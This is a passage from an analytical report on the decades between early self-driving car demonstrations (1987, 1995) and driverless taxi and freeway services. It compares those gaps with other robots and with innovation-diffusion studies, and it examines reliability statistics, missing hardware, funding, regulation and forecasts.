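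The length of the gap also depends on the country. The lane-keeping date is for Japan. American buyers could not get continuous steering combined with adaptive cruise control until model year 2014, which makes the gap from the American drive 19 years instead of 6. The highway date marks a first for the United States, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025).

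The most useful gaps are those in which the demonstration and the product did roughly the same job:

- The van of 1987 followed a clear motorway, and the Nissan Cima of 2001 helped its driver do the same, 14 years later.
- The DARPA race of 2007 put empty vehicles on mock city streets, and empty taxis began carrying the public in Phoenix 13 years later.
- By late 2010 Google's cars had completed ten long routes, some of them on freeways, without the safety driver taking over. The public got driverless freeway rides 15 years later.

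These three gaps are very similar, but it is easy to choose pairs of events that give similar gaps once all the dates are known. The pairs are also imperfect, because Google's cars had a safety driver and the taxis of 2025 did not. If the last gap were measured from Waymo's driverless employee trips, it would be 22 months.

### One delay, measured from two starts

The wait was 38 years from the autobahn runs and 30 years from the American drive. Both waits end with the same Waymo launch, so they count as one case of a long delay, measured from two starting points.

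Both gaps end with Waymo's launch, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence that robots take three decades to reach the public. If Waymo had launched five years later, both gaps would have grown by five years. Averaging them to get 34 years therefore adds no information.

The same is true of the whole table. Its 33 numbers come from only twelve dates: five demonstrations, six product launches and the present year. So each gap in the 1987 row is exactly eight years longer than the corresponding gap in the 1995 row. The columns are not fully independent either, since Waymo's city and highway services use the same cars and much of the same software.

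Different teams ran the two trials using different methods, so the trials provide separate evidence about what computers could do in the 1980s and 1990s, but not about how long the public had to wait.

### The gap that is still open

The gap in the last column may soon close. Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for 'select' customers* reports that in November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to order the Cybercab for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. On 3 December Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would sell "a few" that month. Tesla had not yet finished the software that would keep an owner's car from getting stuck with no way to rescue it, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*.

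If Tesla delivers on time, the gaps in the last column will be 41, 39, 32, 31 and 19 years. Some people will dispute using that delivery as the end point, because the cars will drive only inside the areas where Tesla runs its taxis, and the federal road-safety agency is investigating whether a car without manual controls meets its standards. The invitation list is a weaker objection, because Waymo also began its freeway service with a limited group.

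Until a sale happens, each entry in that column is only a lower bound. Statisticians call such a figure "censored", and it makes any average unreliable. Suppose three inventions took 5, 10 and 15 years to reach a customer, and two more are still unsold after 30. The average gap is 10 years if the unsold two are left out, and 18 if they are counted as 30 years each. The true average is more than 18, but nobody can say by how much, because either of the two may never be sold.

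The median is safer. The median of the five gaps is 15 years, and it will stay 15 however long the two open gaps last. This works only while fewer than half of the gaps are open.

### Other robots

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who helped test the Stanford cart in 1979, gives another example of a thirty-year wait. A robot that tracks its position by measuring its own movements gradually gets lost, because small errors add up. Say it drives 100 metres round a building and its estimate is off by 2 metres when it returns to the door where it started. If it recognises the door, it can calculate its error and correct the positions of everything it recorded on the way. Roboticists call this "loop closing", and it is the basis of the method that many mobile robots now use to build maps.

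In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recounts that he and, independently, Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond of Toulouse presented the idea at the same conference in March 1985. The French pair had tried it on a robot with sonar. Brooks wanted to use a camera and had done no experiments, so only the French work counts as a demonstration. Two other researchers published much better mathematics for it in 1986, and hundreds of people then spent twenty years trying to make it practical. Early in this century, mapping more or less worked with a simple lidar but not with cameras.

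Brooks says the technique took thirty years to start becoming practical. In a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, he said camera-based mapping had fully matured only in the previous three years, which makes the wait closer to forty years. One of his examples is a 2024 system that mapped 258,000 square feet (about 24,000 square metres) in three hours.

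So robot mapping took about as long as the driverless highway ride, and it began in the same year as the Munich van. But Brooks chose the example to argue for steady research funding, and a quick success would not have helped that argument. In the same talk he also gives a general rule, without data, that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%.

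Four kinds of robot that people now buy or use in large numbers took less time than self-driving cars to go from demonstration to everyday product. The dates for warehouse robots and drones are approximate because neither has an agreed first demonstration.

| Robot | Demonstration | First sale | Gap in years | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Electrolux prototype, 1996 | Electrolux Trilobite, 2001 | 5 | Millions sold, but most homes still lack one |
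| Surgical robot | Industrial arm positions a needle for a brain biopsy, 1985 | Da Vinci system, cleared in the US in 2000 | 15 | Most American prostate removals by about 2010 |
| Warehouse robot | Kiva Systems, founded 2003 | Kiva's first customers, about 2006 | 3 or less | Over a million in Amazon's warehouses by 2025 |
| Camera drone | University four-rotor aircraft, early 2000s | Parrot AR.Drone, 2010 | Up to 10 | About a million US registrations by 2018 |

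The last column does not use a single threshold, so it gives only a rough idea of how far each robot has spread.

These gaps depend on the choice of events as much as the self-driving ones do. American regulators cleared a robotic arm that held a surgeon's camera about six years before they cleared da Vinci. Ending the surgical gap with that arm would cut it from 15 years to about 9. Driverless carts were following wires in warehouse floors in the 1950s, so a history of warehouse robots could start half a century before Kiva.

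The products also did less than their names suggest. A surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci system. The first Roomba, which the American company iRobot launched in 2002, cleaned a room without mapping it, so its launch did not depend on the technique that Brooks describes. In this respect, these products are more like the lane-keeping cars of 2001 than the taxis of 2025.

Compared with these four robots, a wait of 13 to 15 years is long but not extraordinary, and a wait of 30 to 40 years is far outside the range. Four hand-picked robots are weak evidence for either judgement, so larger samples are useful, even though they contain few robots.

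### How long other inventions took

Studies of new products report typical lags ranging from 7 years to more than 50. Most of the difference comes from which events each study treats as the start and end of the lag.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, timed 32 household products sold in the United States, counting from the last patent before launch, when development was nearly complete. Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009) started much earlier, following 29 radical innovations from the first concept to the mass market.

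Ortt and Egyedi, in *Do pre-existing standards and regulations hamper or stimulate the development and diffusion*, come closest to this report's definition of a demonstration. For each of 50 high-tech products, from dynamite to Bluetooth, they counted from the first time someone showed the main components working in practice, even if the result was crude. They then recorded the dates of the first sale and the start of large-scale production. Ortt (2010), in *Are the Pre-Diffusion Phases Shortening?*, measured the same stages as a single period for 53 products.

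Two other studies include the period after launch. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the time from the first sale until sales took off in 30 American markets. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) tracks 13 energy and consumer technologies from the first laboratory prototype until the number in use reached 20% of its peak.

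| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 | Last patent before launch | Substantial sales | Median 7, range 0–23 |
| Ortt and Egyedi | 50 | Working demonstration | First sale | Average 12.5 |
| Ortt and Egyedi | 50 | First sale | Large-scale production | Average 7.5 |
| Ortt | 53 | Working demonstration | Large-scale production | Average 16 |
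| Bayus and colleagues | 30 | First sale | Sales take-off | Median 9, range 1–36 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | Laboratory prototype | First sale | Median 18, range 5–37 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | Median 32, range 20–69 |
| Golder and colleagues | 29 | First concept | Mass market | Average at least 50 |

The median for Bayus and colleagues comes from subtracting the dates in their list.

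Even careful researchers disagree about how long the same product took to reach the market. Ortt and Egyedi date the cellular phone's first demonstration to 1962, while Kohli and colleagues and Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1970. All agree that sales began in 1983, so the phone took either 21 or 13 years to go on sale. Ortt's two figures for the time from demonstration to large-scale production, 16 years and about 20, also differ more than one would expect for two samples of almost the same size and kind.

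The 12.5-year average is the best comparison for a gap between a demonstration and a first sale. The three matched self-driving gaps of 13, 14 and 15 years are close to it. The 30 years from the American drive to the highway taxi are more than twice the average, and the 38 years from the autobahn runs are about three times it.

Lane-departure warning, the simplest self-driving product, also falls in the normal range on Gross and colleagues' measure of common use, the time to reach 20% of peak use. About 28% of all American cars had it in 2023. If nearly every car eventually has it, it passed 20% of its peak by then, at most 28 years after the American drive. The median in their sample is 32 years. Driverless taxis have barely begun, so their gap on this measure is still unknown.

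The car itself had the longest lag of the 13 technologies. Gross and colleagues count 69 years, from the first petrol vehicle in 1885 to 1954, when American households had 53 million vehicles, a fifth of the 2014 peak of 258 million. Cars were already common on American streets in the 1920s, but the date is so late because the number of cars kept growing for decades as the population and incomes grew, which raised the peak. If the peak rises again, the car's lag will become longer.

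The sample also includes one unfinished gap, which could change the median because there are only 13 cases. In 2016 LED lights were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes, short of the 20% mark, but Gross and colleagues entered them at 24 years, the time elapsed by then. If LEDs reached the mark by 2024, the median remains 32 years. If they took longer, it rises, to 39 years at most.

Gross and colleagues found that products which replaced something familiar, such as flat-screen televisions, spread faster than products that created a new market, with a median of 27 years compared with 35.5. The groups contain only five and four products, however, and two of the four in the slower group took less than 30 years. A driverless taxi might belong in the faster group because it does the job of an ordinary taxi on existing roads, although it also needed new rules.

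A product that goes on sale quickly can still take a long time to become common. According to Ortt and Egyedi, the plasma screen went on sale after 7 years but took another 30 to reach large-scale production, while the phone took 21 years to go on sale and then spread almost at once. Among the household products studied by Kohli and colleagues, those that took longer to launch also tended to take longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.54 without the dishwasher, which took 23 years to launch and another 49 to peak.

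In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a solid product to mass adoption, even though copies cost almost nothing, and that hardware takes longer still. He has self-driving cars in mind, since he first heard a talk about Dickmanns's van in 1987. But his estimate is a judgement from experience, and some hardware has been much quicker. In the list by Bayus and colleagues, sales of compact disc players took off about a year after the first sale, and sales of cellular phones after about two.

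Ortt studied products invented between 1837 and 1998 and found no proof of the common belief that these lags are getting shorter. Kohli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between a product's launch year and the time it took to launch. Neither study covers products from the past twenty years.

### The demonstrations that led nowhere

All of these averages are flawed because they include only products that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies. Kohli and colleagues did the same, partly because data on products that never sold is hard to find. Ortt and Egyedi mention mechanical television, which used moving parts to scan the picture. It worked, but electronic television replaced it before it could spread. Their sample of 50 includes electronic television but not mechanical television.

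To judge a new demonstration, an observer needs to know how many earlier ones led to products, as well as how long those products took. Suppose 100 robots each perform a task for the first time, 40 of them become products after an average of 12 years, and the other 60 never do. A historian who later studies the products will correctly report an average of 12 years. But someone who saw all 100 demonstrations and expected a product from each in about 12 years would have been wrong most of the time.

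Steering by buried magnets worked in the 1997 demonstration near San Diego, but car makers chose cameras instead. A list of successful products would therefore include those descended from RALPH, which used a camera, and omit the magnets.

Hyperloop, a proposal to send passenger pods through tubes at very high speed, is a more recent case. Brooks notes that all the companies formed to commercialise it have now shut down. Until they did, their gaps would have counted as open. Outsiders may be unable to tell a slow success from a failure for decades, as with the plasma screen in the 1980s.

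Lists of successes also make recent technology seem to spread faster than it does. A study published in 2018 can include something invented in 1998 only if it spread within 20 years, but it can include older inventions that took longer. Gross and colleagues noticed that the newer products in their sample seemed to have spread more quickly, but they warned that their method could produce part of that pattern and that confirming it would require a larger sample.

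Memory biases the picture in the opposite direction, toward long gaps, because people tell stories about inventions that took surprisingly long and rarely remark on products that arrived on schedule. Self-driving cars are famous partly because they were late, so they are not a random sample of the robots demonstrated in the 1980s and 1990s. A list of well-known delays will show gaps of thirty and forty years, compared with ten or fifteen for a list of successful products, and neither list will include failures in their proper proportion.

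Kohli and colleagues begin their article with the zipper and the dishwasher, two of the slowest household products on record to reach the market. Of the 32 products they measured, 14 took five years or less, and the electric carving knife arrived in the same year as its patent.

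## Why did it take decades?

Poor reliability caused most of the delay. The automated cars of 1995 failed every few miles, whereas people drive hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes. Much of the equipment that later narrowed this gap did not exist yet. Research money also ran out for several years and some laws changed late, but these caused less of the delay.

### Five factors of ten

On the way to Odense in 1995, the Munich group's car VaMP averaged about 9 km (5.6 miles) between system resets. By comparison, for every 100 million miles Americans drove in 2013, there were 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths, according to *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Many crashes go unreported, and the true number of crashes may be about 382.

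| Event | Average miles between events | Multiple of VaMP's distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaMP's system resets, 1995 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Waymo test car returns control to its safety driver, 2017 | 5,596 | 1,000 |
| Crash with a human driver, including unreported crashes | 262,000 | 47,000 |
| Reported crash with a human driver | 526,000 | 94,000 |
| Reported injury | 1.3 million | 230,000 |
| Death | 92 million | 16 million |

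Human drivers travel about 100,000 times as far between reported crashes as VaMP's 5.6 miles between resets, and about 10 million times as far between deaths. The gap is somewhat smaller if we count only the times a person took over, because VaMP's computer could often restart itself. If takeovers were ten times rarer than resets, the gap for reported crashes was still a factor of about 10,000.

The Waymo figure comes from California, where companies had to report every "disengagement" of their test cars. Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo's Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) explains that this meant handing control back to a human because the system had failed or because traffic, weather or the road required it. Waymo had 63 in 352,545 miles, according to The Drive's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Are the Most Competent, CA Reports Say*. That rate is about a thousand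 times better than VaMP's twenty-two years earlier.

Progress was uneven even at Waymo. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017) puts the distance its cars drove per intervention in 2016 at around 5,000 miles, four times the 2015 distance. In 2017 it rose by only about 12%.

The table compares unlike events, because many interventions don't prevent a crash. If one in a hundred of Waymo's disengagements would otherwise have ended in a crash, its test cars of 2017 would have crashed about once every 560,000 miles, roughly as often as people do. If one in five would have, the cars would have crashed every 28,000 miles, nearly twenty times as often as people. Engineers can analyse a takeover to estimate what the car would have done, but outsiders usually see only the number of disengagements.

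A safety driver's interventions can also make a system look safer than it is. When VaMP's vision system shut down at roadworks, the safety driver steered and nobody was in danger, but the same shutdown at 120 km/h could kill someone if the car had no driver.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Even a car as safe as a human driver would have to travel an enormous distance to prove it. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance with a short piece of algebra.

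Suppose a car has F fatal failures per mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − F, and its chance of getting through *n* miles in a row is (1 − F)ⁿ. We want a clean record so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3. When F is tiny, the bottom is almost exactly −F. So

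*n* ≈ 3 / F

After *n* miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per mile.

To show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count should also start again whenever engineers change the software in a way that could affect safety.

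Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to record about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

By 1997 the two Munich vehicles had driven about 10,000 km under computer control. Even if they had never failed, that distance would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that they failed less than once every 3,300 km on average. By 2015 Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, but that was still too little driving to usefully compare their injury or death rates with those of human drivers.

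Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies need evidence beyond test drives. Their threshold of 275 million miles limited what anyone could prove before launch but did not prevent a launch. Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020, when its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver. Its total was still slightly short of 275 million in June 2026.

Injuries and crashes are common enough to test. By the same rule, showing that a self-driving car matches the human rate takes about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. A well-funded company can drive that far, but the university teams of the 1990s could not.

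### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow improvement in reliability a "march of nines". In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says a system that works 90% of the time has its first nine. The second nine brings it to 99%, the third to 99.9%, and each takes about as much work as the one before.

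If he is right, an impressive demonstration can come very early. Karpathy recalls a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, in one of the cars that later became Waymo's, which made him think the product was close. The public got driverless rides in Phoenix six years later and rides on freeways eleven years later.

Karpathy attributes the long gap between demonstration and product to the serious consequences of failure. A film recommendation program can go on sale when it works 90% or 99% of the time, but a self-driving car must be more reliable. He thinks Tesla gained two or three "nines" of reliability in his five years there, each nine being a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 1% to 0.1%.

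Nines can also describe the distance between failures. A car that fails once every 100 miles drives 99% of its miles without failing, which is two nines, and one that fails once every million miles has six. *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*, an article in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses this method to rate the American minivan of 1995 at 1.7 nines, human drivers at 5.7 at best, and Waymo at 6 to 6.3.

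So the minivan was four nines less reliable than a human driver. Closing that gap would take seven to ten years at Karpathy's pace, and forty at the ten years per nine that Rodney Brooks suggests. The comparison is loose, because the minivan's figure is based on miles the computer failed to steer, while the others are based on crashes in which the driver or the car was at fault.

Karpathy's rule is one engineer's impression, but there is good reason to expect each nine to be hard. Suppose engineers need to see a type of failure 100 times before they can fix it reliably. If it happens once every 1,000 miles, they need 100,000 miles of driving. Once they have fixed everything that common, the remaining failures might each happen once every 10,000 miles, and fixing one would take a million miles. To keep gaining nines at a steady pace, a team needs ten times as much driving for each one, from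 a larger fleet or from simulation.

Some rare cases are also hard to anticipate. Todd Jochem, who rode in the minivan in 1995, gives an example in Lindahl (2026), *Todd Jochem on the evolution of autonomous vehicles*. In winter, people in Pittsburgh put chairs in parking spaces to reserve them. Locals know what the chairs mean, but a car from another city may never have encountered this.

### From 98% to 100%, coast to coast

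Four drives across the United States show how much a car can improve while its headline percentage barely moves.

| Drive | Distance | Share automated | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon minivan, Pittsburgh to San Diego, July 1995 | 2,849 miles | 98.2% | Steered |
| Delphi Audi, San Francisco to New York, spring 2015 | 3,400 miles | 99% | Steered and controlled speed |
| David Moss's Tesla, California to South Carolina, December 2025 | Over 2,700 miles | 100% | Did all the driving, including to chargers |
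| Alex Roy's Tesla, Los Angeles to New York, January 2026 | 3,081 miles | 100%, apart from one accidental touch of the wheel | Did all the driving, including to chargers |

A person sat in the driver's seat and watched the road on all four.

Delphi, a car-parts supplier, fitted its Audi with cameras, radar and lasers. The software came from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off company, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The Associated Press article *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (2015) describes two interventions, one in a construction zone where traffic was weaving and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane to give room to police stopped on the right shoulder. Bright sun still troubled the cameras, as it had in 1995, but the car could now rely on radar when that happened.

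If those were the only two interventions, the Audi averaged one every 1,700 miles. It also controlled its own speed and coped with traffic circles and heavy rain, but its 99% is only slightly higher than 98.2%. Once the percentage of distance driven autonomously is close to 100, it can rise very little, even if the car can do much more.

The Tesla drives went further. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that Moss's car crossed the country in just under three days, handling every turn and charging stop, as part of more than 12,000 miles without an intervention. A few weeks later, Roy's team made the Los Angeles to New York trip that Elon Musk had promised in 2016. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the car drove through snow squalls, and that the team left one member at a rest stop in Pennsylvania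 while the car made a 90-minute detour to come back, rather than take over.

These drives are strong evidence that the cars have improved greatly since 1995, but weak evidence that a car could do without its driver. By the rule of three, a perfect trip of 3,081 miles shows only that the car probably needs help less than once every 1,000 miles or so. Moss's 12,000 miles raise that distance to about 4,000. Human drivers go more than a hundred times as far between reported crashes.

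Even that is generous, because the rule assumes that someone chose the trip in advance and would have reported it whatever happened, but Roy's team had tested one version of the software after another on the route. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles on average has only about a 5% chance of driving from Los Angeles to New York without help. If twenty such cars set out, there is about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, and people will hear about that trip rather than the failures.

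A supervisor who wants a perfect record may also put up with behaviour that an ordinary driver would stop, so whether a drive has no interventions depends partly on how much the supervisor will tolerate.

### What equipment was missing?

The teams of the 1990s lacked several things that later cars relied on.

| Input | In the cars of 1995 | When it arrived | Later systems that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
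| Fast, cheap processors | Dozens of processors in VaMP, one portable computer in the minivan | Gradually | All of them |
| Accurate civilian GPS | Approximate positions only | From May 2000 | The DARPA racers |
| Lidar that scans the whole scene | None | 2005 to 2007 | Waymo, but not Tesla |
| Detailed road maps | None | Around 2010 | Waymo, Super Cruise, Drive Pilot |
| Deep learning | Only very small neural networks | From 2012 | Waymo and Tesla |

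Processors matter most, since every other item on the list except GPS depends on them. In the early 1990s, Dickmanns's students wrote programs to recognise moving people and to work out the shape of moving objects, but Dickmanns recalls that the computers were too slow to run either in real time. A car must recognise pedestrians to drive safely in a city, however well it follows lanes.

According to Dickmanns (2024), in *Why Expectation-Based, Multi-focal, Saccadic Vision for Vehicles?*, processors have improved tenfold every four or five years since the 1970s. At that rate, the computers of 2025 were between one million and thirty million times as powerful as those of 1995. Spending more money could not have brought much of this improvement forward. Ten times as many processors would have put VaMP four or five years ahead, but its vision system already cost more than the car, and the extra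 hardware would have needed space and power.

GPS was too imprecise in 1995 to keep a car in its lane or even to identify which lane the car was in. Dickmanns's group later used the civilian signal to help find landmarks, but it gave a position only once a second, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time. In May 2000 the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal. The better racing teams of 2005 and 2007 combined GPS with correction signals and motion sensors to get much more precise positions.

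Lidar measures distance directly, so it avoids the delay VaMP had when another car cut in. By 2007 teams could buy a rotating unit with 64 lasers that scanned the car's whole surroundings many times a second. However, Tesla's drives across the country show that a supervised car can manage with cameras instead. Whether cameras alone are safe enough without supervision is still disputed.

A detailed map shows where the lanes, signs and traffic lights should be, so the car only has to find what has changed. Roadworks are a weak point because they can make the map wrong overnight.

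Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Karpathy dates the field's turn towards it to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet had about 60 million connections, roughly 15,000 times as many as ALVINN, the network that steered Carnegie Mellon's vehicles before 1995. Both networks used the same basic idea, so this part of the delay was largely a wait for faster processors and larger image collections.

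Impressive demonstrations were possible without deep learning. Boss won the 2007 city race without it, and Google's cars finished their ten long routes in 2010, two years before AlexNet. The public service came a decade after those drives, so deep learning probably mattered more for rare cases than for ordinary driving.

Products arrived in an order that fits this account. Lane keeping needed only a camera and a cheap processor, and Nissan sold it six years after the American drive. Driverless taxis used everything in the table and reached city streets 25 years after the drive.

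### Who paid, and when did they stop?

PROMETHEUS, the European programme behind the Paris demonstration, had a budget of about €750 million, much of it for work unrelated to self-driving. The final event in October 1994 also included emergency calls, fleet management and route guidance. The two self-driving saloons were a modest part of the programme. Dickmanns writes that he agreed to attempt them if the project could pay for twenty researchers, and was surprised when it did.

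PROMETHEUS was a seven-year programme that ended on schedule. A smaller European project then supported the move to faster processors that made the Odense trip possible.

The partnership between Daimler-Benz and the Munich group ended in 1996. According to Dickmanns, the company wanted simple driver-assistance systems with cameras fixed to the car, while his group wanted cameras that could turn like eyes and a system that could drive on any road. He says the group left to concentrate on a joint project that the German and American defence ministries were setting up for vehicles on minor roads and open ground. The Dyna-Vision timeline lists that project's final German demonstration in 2001, on a test track. The team that had gone furthest on the motorway still had money, but was no longer working towards a motorway product.

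In the United States, the government withdrew its support for automated highways, which the National Academies describe as perhaps the most ambitious idea in the 1991 law on transport technology. By June 1997, two months before the San Diego demonstration, the Department of Transportation was proposing major changes to the programme, according to GAO's *Surface Transportation* (1997). The department also asked 15 experts for an independent review but, TR News reports, announced the end of the consortium's funding before they had finished.

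Money was short, and the US Department of Transportation preferred safety devices that could reach drivers soon. The experts agreed that the programme should not continue. Their report, *National Automated Highway System Research Program Review*, cites "daunting technical, social, and institutional issues". It also points out that the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge them objectively.

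The successor programme's first awards, worth $12.7 million, went mainly to truck makers, according to WardsAuto's *Tech Trends Big Rigs Haul in DOT Funding*. The new money was for nearer-term safety technology.

From 1997 to 2004, there was no large public programme to build a car that could drive on a highway with nobody at the wheel. Car makers did not take on the work, because they were developing products they could sell, such as the lane-keeping systems of 2001.

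DARPA's races ended the quiet period by offering prizes of only $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005, although the teams and their sponsors spent far more. In the nineteen months between the two races, the longest distance driven rose from just over 7 miles to the full 132-mile course. Sensors and processors cannot have improved much in so short a time, so most of the gain must have come from people working hard on the problem, which is the best evidence that the field had lacked effort as well as equipment.

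Spending grew enormously after Google began its project in 2009. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its self-driving company, Cruise, between 2016 and the end of 2024, when it gave up on robotaxis. That was many times the whole budget of PROMETHEUS, but it did not produce a lasting service. Waymo did produce one, though Karpathy argued in 2025 that it had done so by accepting costs that the business could not yet cover, while noting that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. If he is right, investors made robotaxis available sooner by covering the losses.

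### When did the law allow it?

Law delayed eyes-off driving more than it delayed driverless taxis. A 1968 United Nations treaty, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is in control of it. In March 2016, an amendment allowed automated systems as long as the driver could override them or switch them off. Germany passed its own law on eyes-off driving in 2017.

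Car makers still needed technical rules to build to. Japan's new traffic law took effect in April 2020, and Honda began leasing its eyes-off Legend eleven months later. The United Nations regulation for eyes-off systems came into force in January 2021, and Mercedes-Benz won approval for Drive Pilot in December 2021, also after eleven months. Both companies seem to have been waiting for permission, but regulators also tend to write rules when manufacturers are nearly ready, so the wait may have been shorter than it seems.

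The regulation also limited the first version of Drive Pilot to 60 km/h. In January 2023 the legal limit rose to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised the system's top speed to only 95 km/h, so by then something other than the legal limit was keeping it from going faster.

American law was more permissive. Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011, and many states had no rule against them at all. Steve Mahan took his driverless ride through Austin in 2015, two years before Texas passed a law on the subject. California was stricter and required a test driver until April 2018. But permission was not the last obstacle. Waymo received permission to test in California without a test driver in October 2018, but did not give driverless rides to the public in San Francisco until late 2022. It also had permission to carry paying passengers on freeways twenty months before it opened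 that service.

### Would more money have helped?

If the delay was mostly idle time, steady funding could have removed much of it. If the main causes were rare events and slow computers, money would have helped much less. The thirty years from the American drive to Waymo's freeway service divide roughly as follows:

| Period | Years | Work on driverless highway cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 2 | Public programmes still running |
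| 1997–2004 | 7 | No large programme |
| 2004–2009 | 5 | DARPA's races and their aftermath |
| 2009–2025 | 16 | Google and Waymo, later with many rivals |

The idle period lasted at most seven years, less than a quarter of the total wait. More than half of the wait came after one of the world's richest companies started working on the problem, with freeways as a goal from the start.

If DARPA had held its first race in 1997 instead of 2004, self-driving cars would not have arrived a full seven years sooner. The teams would have had processors about 25 to 55 times slower, by Dickmanns's rule, and a GPS signal that the government was still degrading. They could have made progress on planning and software design, as the rapid gains of 2004 and 2005 suggest, but they would have reached the limits of their equipment sooner.

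Money can help with rare events because it buys more driving. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, while a thousand cars need fifteen months. But this works only when cars are cheap enough to build in large numbers and computers are fast enough to learn from the recordings, so the same spending was worth far more in 2015 than in 1995. In 1995 each copy of VaMP would have cost more than two Mercedes saloons and needed a crew of two, and no computer of the time could have made much use of the huge amount of video that a thousand copies would have collected.

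Waymo offered driverless rides in cities for five years before it offered them on freeways. It might have reached freeways earlier if it had put them first, and this is the strongest argument that there was a faster route. But Waymo would then have started where a car's mistakes can do the most damage, without the experience its taxis gained on slower streets.

Steady funding from 1997 might plausibly have brought the first driverless highway ride forward by three to five years. It seems unlikely to have saved fifteen, given how long the work took once money was plentiful. In early November 2026, almost a year after the freeway launch, Waymo's cars were still driving into closed lanes, which suggests that handling rare cases required more time than even Waymo had spent on it.

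## How well did people forecast the arrival of self-driving cars?

Most forecasts that gave a date for self-driving cars were too early, often by five years or more. Nearly all the firm promises that company executives made in the 2010s failed. Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic, was more accurate than the executives, but one important kind of taxi service arrived eight years before he expected it.

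How accurate a forecast was depends on which event counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. Most forecasts can be judged against one of three events: the first driverless taxi rides for the public, in Phoenix in 2020; the first driverless freeway rides for the public, in November 2025; and the first sale of a driverless car to a private buyer, which had not happened by early December 2026.

### What the builders expected

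In 2015 Dean Pomerleau, who wrote the steering program for the American drive, told Carnegie Mellon University that in 1995 his group had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. The Phoenix taxis arrived five years after the end of that range, and the freeway rides ten years after it. Pomerleau was recalling the forecast two decades later, and people tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were.

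He then estimated that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available in another five or ten years, or between 2020 and 2025. Waymo's two launches came at either end of that range. Few forecasts of the time did as well, but if he meant cars that people could buy, he was too early again.

Google was more hopeful. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017) dates the company's first public trial, for residents of Phoenix, to April 2017, five months before Brin's deadline. Those cars still had test drivers, so his forecast was three years too early unless supervised rides count.

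Most of the work remaining in 2012 concerned rare cases. Google's cars had already completed their ten long routes, which may have made five years seem more than enough. Brooks counts this mistake, underestimating the time from a demonstration to wide use, among his "seven deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI.

Elon Musk was wrong even about when a demonstration would happen. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself between Los Angeles and New York by the end of 2017. Tesla owners first completed a self-driven trip between the two cities in January 2026, eight years late and with a person supervising.

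### What the companies promised

The table takes its forecasts from a history of self-driving cars that the news site Quartz compiled in 2019.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Cars with "complete autonomous capability" | 2018 | No |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | No. Tesla's taxi service opened in 2025 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | A Ford with no steering wheel or pedals, for use in a limited area | 2021 | No |
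| John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | No |
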